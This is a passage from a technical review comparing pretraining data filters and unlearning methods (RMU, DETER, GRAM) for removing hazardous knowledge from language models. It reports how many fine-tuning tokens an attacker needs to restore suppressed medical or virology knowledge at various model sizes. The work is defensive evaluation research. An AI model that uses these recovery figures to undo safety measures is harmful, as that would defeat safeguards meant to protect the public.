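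Rathi and Radford found the same reversal when they measured both the starting point and the recovery by loss on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, their RMU model started with about three times the loss of the model with token removal, yet it needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to reach parity. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found something similar with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. In their 800-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but much less of the effect of filtering. Circuit breaking also fits this pattern, since it had the best multiple-choice scores in the biology study but failed quickly under fine-tuning.

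Static tests can also be misleading about suppression during pretraining. At 224 million parameters, the version of DETER with a shared optimiser record had a much higher loss on medical text than the version with separate records, but its suppression took less fine-tuning to undo. It also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

### How far the static order can be trusted for filters

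Document and token filtering ranked in the same order on both tests at all four of Glarou and Jaggi's model sizes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering also had the larger effect on static tests at every size, and at 1.8 billion parameters it took more fine-tuning to undo. These results support using static tests to choose between filters, since neither filter trains the model to hide anything.

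One table by itself would be weak evidence, because two unrelated tests would rank two filters in the same order half the time. The repeated result at other model sizes helps, but less than four independent experiments would, because Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifiers throughout and pretrained each model only once. The two filters also have very different effects, with one raising medical task loss more than twice as much as the other. A static test that can rank them might not be able to rank neighbouring thresholds of a single filter.

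The type of static test also matters. In Rathi and Radford's multiple-choice tests at 1.8 billion parameters, models with either filter scored close to chance on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, so these scores can't show which filter removed more knowledge. The difference between the filters was clearer when the models answered health questions in their own words and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures), and document filtering had a milder effect.

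A developer should also consider how each method affects performance on neighbouring subjects. At 1.03 billion parameters, DETER raised medical task loss about seven times as much as biology task loss. The ratio was about four for RMU and three for each of the filters. A developer who ranked the methods by this ratio would have chosen DETER without running any fine-tuning, but would still have placed RMU above token filtering.

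### Parity on papers without parity on answers

The tests disagree on the best method partly because the table's static column uses answers to medical questions, while its recovery column uses loss on medical papers. When Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on the papers before fine-tuning, DETER already had the highest, at 8.04 above the twin, compared with 4.05 for RMU and 0.21 for the document filter. The three rank in the same order by how many tokens the fine-tuning attack needed. However, RMU raised loss 19 times as much as the document filter did, while the attack on it took only 1.5 times as many tokens.

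Glarou and Jaggi also measured medical task loss when each model reached parity on the papers. These are the results at 521 million parameters, again as rises above the twin's loss before fine-tuning.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | At parity on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filter | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |

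The document-filtered model had caught up with its twin at predicting medical papers, but it was no better than before at answering medical questions. Its task loss had risen slightly, perhaps because training on papers had made it less adapted to the question-and-answer format. This supports the earlier explanation that such a short attack mostly teaches the style of medical papers.

RMU's task loss fell almost to the document filter's level, as one would expect if RMU had only suppressed what the filtered model could already do. DETER's loss took 1.58 million tokens to fall to the token filter's level, which the token filter reached after 0.18 million.

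The ranking of the methods also depends on how long the attack lasts. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their 1.03-billion-parameter models to about 16 million tokens, far beyond parity on the papers. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout, but by the end the token-filtered model matched it. DETER looks much better than token filtering against an attacker with a few hundred thousand tokens of medical text, but offers no clear advantage against one with 16 million tokens who wants answers to medical questions. An evaluator should choose the measure and the number of fine-tuning tokens before ranking the methods, or report the whole fine-tuning curve.

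### The static effect grows with size

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If the unfiltered models' loss falls with computation C as C^(−α), the slowdown is

(L_filtered / L_twin)^(1/α)

where both losses are for models trained with the same computation. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect in larger models, because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly with added computation than the unfiltered models' did.

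A small increase in loss can correspond to a large slowdown. Loss falls slowly with computation, so α is small and the exponent 1/α is large. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), a loss 10% above the twin's would mean a 7-fold slowdown, and a loss 50% above it would mean a 3,300-fold slowdown.

With 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so a 30-fold slowdown means the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the unfiltered model would have 22 million. The effect is clearly very large, but the exact figure of 7,000 is doubtful. The smallest model in Rathi and Radford's main series has 61 million parameters and used about 890 times less computation than the largest, so the figure appears to come from extending the curve beyond the models they trained.

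The slowdown also exaggerates how much harder token filtering is to undo than document filtering. The slowdown was over 230 times as large for token removal, but the fine-tuning attack needed only about nine times as many tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the difference was smaller still, at 2.2 times. They set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, even though this removed much harmless text, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed medical documents against harmless ones removed. A stricter document filter leaves less for a token filter to improve on. The two teams also used different optimisers, and Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger, so the filter settings may not explain the whole difference.

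Roland and colleagues found that the static effect keeps growing up to 5 billion parameters. They trained models at seven sizes, starting at 50 million parameters, again with about 20 tokens per parameter. The filtered models trained on general text and virology but not on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. For each filtered model, they measured what fraction of its training the unfiltered twin needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects. This fraction fell as the models grew, while the filtered models' performance on virology and general text stayed close to the twins'. They trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes. The static effect also grew with size in the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues.

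Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from permitted text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement on cybersecurity comes from text about cybersecurity, which the filter removes.

The trend may not continue indefinitely, because larger models may learn more from the text that a filter misses, and the amount of that text grows with the training data. A filter that misses 1% of medical documents would let through about 700 times as much medical text in a run on 15 trillion tokens as in a run on the 20.6 billion tokens used for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. A fact that appears once in the smaller dataset might then appear hundreds of times in the larger one.

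The models with up to 5 billion parameters don't test this possibility, because Roland and colleagues sorted most of their data by source, so they had almost perfect labels. When they hid half the labels at 800 million parameters, filtering became much weaker, and the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as its twin had after 85% of its training. Their own method, GRAM, lowered this figure to 60%. GRAM gives each subject a small module inside the network and deletes the module after training. Updates from unlabelled documents on a subject seem to collect in that subject's module, so deleting it removes some of what the model learned from them. Rathi and Radford did use a real classifier, with errors, and the static effect still grew up to 1.8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the effect keeps growing at larger sizes with an imperfect filter.

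### Do larger models recover more easily?

Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a proportion of pretraining computation, to reach parity. Maiwald and colleagues found that the fraction of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rises with model size, which they describe as contrary to Rathi and Radford's result.

The two fractions have different denominators. Rathi and Radford increased the pretraining text in step with the parameters, so their largest model trained on 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues used about 315 billion tokens at every size. If D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and N the number of parameters, the fraction of pretraining computation in Rathi and Radford's set-up is

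6ND / (6N × 20N) = D / 20N

If every model needed the same D, this fraction would fall 30-fold from Rathi and Radford's smallest model to their largest, but it would stay the same in the protein study.

Rathi and Radford report their recovery results only as a share of pretraining, but Glarou and Jaggi give absolute token counts for models with the same architecture.

| Parameters | Document filter: tokens to parity | Per million pretraining tokens | DETER: tokens to parity | Per million pretraining tokens |
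|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 58 | 0.39 million | 173 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 27 | 0.47 million | 105 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 12 | 1.58 million | 152 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 5 | 2.09 million | 101 |

For the document filter, the attack's share of pretraining computation fell about twelvefold as models grew, while the number of tokens it needed fell by only a quarter. The attack's total computation rose sevenfold, because larger models need more computation per token. The problem with fractions is even clearer for DETER, which took five times as many tokens to undo at the largest size as at the smallest, even though the share of pretraining fell.

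Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappears when the results are expressed in tokens. However, the number of tokens needed to undo a document filter stayed roughly flat in these language models but rose with size in the protein models. The flat result is weak evidence against a rise, because the attack took only two or three steps at every size. A model can satisfy the measure by learning the style of a paper, which leaves little room for a trend to appear. The number of tokens needed to undo token filtering rose from 0.16 to 0.23 million, although Glarou and Jaggi had made the filter stricter at the largest size.

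Roland and colleagues fixed the attack at about half a million tokens for each removed subject, whatever the model's size, and larger filtered models recovered less. This result also depends partly on the unfiltered twin used for comparison. At 50 million parameters, the twin had trained on roughly 2.5 million tokens of each subject, so the attacker's text was a fifth of that amount. At 5 billion parameters, the twin had trained on about 250 million, so the attacker's text was only 0.2%. The larger filtered models had more to catch up on, so their lower recovery does not necessarily mean they were worse at learning from the same text.

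Someone planning an attack has to obtain the text and pay for the computation, so the absolute amounts of both are the right measure of how hard recovery is. The share of pretraining is useful for comparing fine-tuning a filtered model with pretraining an unfiltered one from scratch.

### Small models get the order right more often than the margin

A developer who compared document and token filtering at 113 million parameters would have reached the same conclusion as at 1.03 billion. Comparisons that include suppression transfer less well to larger models. At 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's static and fine-tuning tests ranked all four methods in the same order, so a developer might have concluded that the static test, which takes less compute, was enough. RMU ranked above DETER on the static test only in the two larger models.

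The size of an advantage is even harder to predict. DETER needed 3.05 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the document filter at 113 million parameters and 4.07 times as many at 224 million. If the ratio kept growing as a power of model size, it would be about 8 at 1.03 billion parameters. The measured ratio was 20, even though Glarou and Jaggi had weakened the suppression at that size. An extrapolation from two points could just as easily have overestimated the advantage.

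The best settings also changed with model size. Glarou and Jaggi had to weaken the suppression at 1.03 billion parameters to limit the damage to general performance. The best time to start it changed too. At 224 million parameters, starting after 60% of pretraining, rather than at once, raised the effort needed to recover the suppressed knowledge by two thirds. At 521 million, the increase was only 18%, and the late start did clearly more harm to biology performance. GRAM's virology performance also departed from the trend at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to settings that interact with model size.

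A filter has fewer settings to get wrong, but its threshold may still need to change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filtering gives a better balance between removing medical knowledge and preserving other knowledge when the model is large enough to learn the permitted subjects from the remaining data. A very small proxy could therefore make a strict filter look more damaging than it would be in the final model. Testing the leading settings at two or three sizes would show whether their ranking is stable, and the small runs would add little computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining a 113-million-parameter model takes about 1/83 of the computation needed for a 1.03-billion-parameter model.

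### What each test adds to the cost of a proxy

Pretraining takes nearly all the compute. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens, and its unfiltered twin trained on as many. Any number of filters can be compared with the same twin, so testing five filters takes six pretraining runs.

Static tests need very little computation compared with pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used about 35,000 questions. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring the questions would take about 0.1% of the pretraining computation even if every question and answer filled the model's 2,048-token context. Most of the questions are short, so the real figure is much lower.

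One fine-tuning run to parity took at most 0.01% of the pretraining tokens, and the longer attack took 0.08%. Finding good settings takes more compute than the final run. Trying 15 combinations of settings with three random seeds, at 100 steps each, would use 184 million tokens, or 0.9% of pretraining. If the evaluator also measures loss on a million held-out tokens after every step, each measurement takes about eight times as much compute as the step itself. A smaller held-out sample or less frequent measurement would avoid most of this extra compute.

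The share depends on the length of the attack and the size of the pretraining run. A full run of the long biology attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and a full run in the protein study used about 0.4%. An open-book test takes even less computation than fine-tuning. The model reads fewer than a million tokens to answer a thousand questions with and without a 500-token abstract, so most of the work is writing and checking the questions.

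Developers can't save much computation by testing a filter on only the later part of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective, so a model that switches to filtered data late is a poor substitute for one that never saw the removed text. GRAM can save computation when a developer wants to study several subjects. Roland and colleagues used one training run to approximate five separately filtered models, with about a fifth of the computation. But missing labels affect GRAM less than they affect a filter, so GRAM would make a filter that misses hazardous text look better than it is.

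If a developer has spare compute, pretraining each model a second time with a different random seed would probably be more useful than searching longer for attack settings. This would double the pretraining compute, but it would show how much of the difference between two methods comes from chance in pretraining, which can't be measured by repeatedly fine-tuning the same model.
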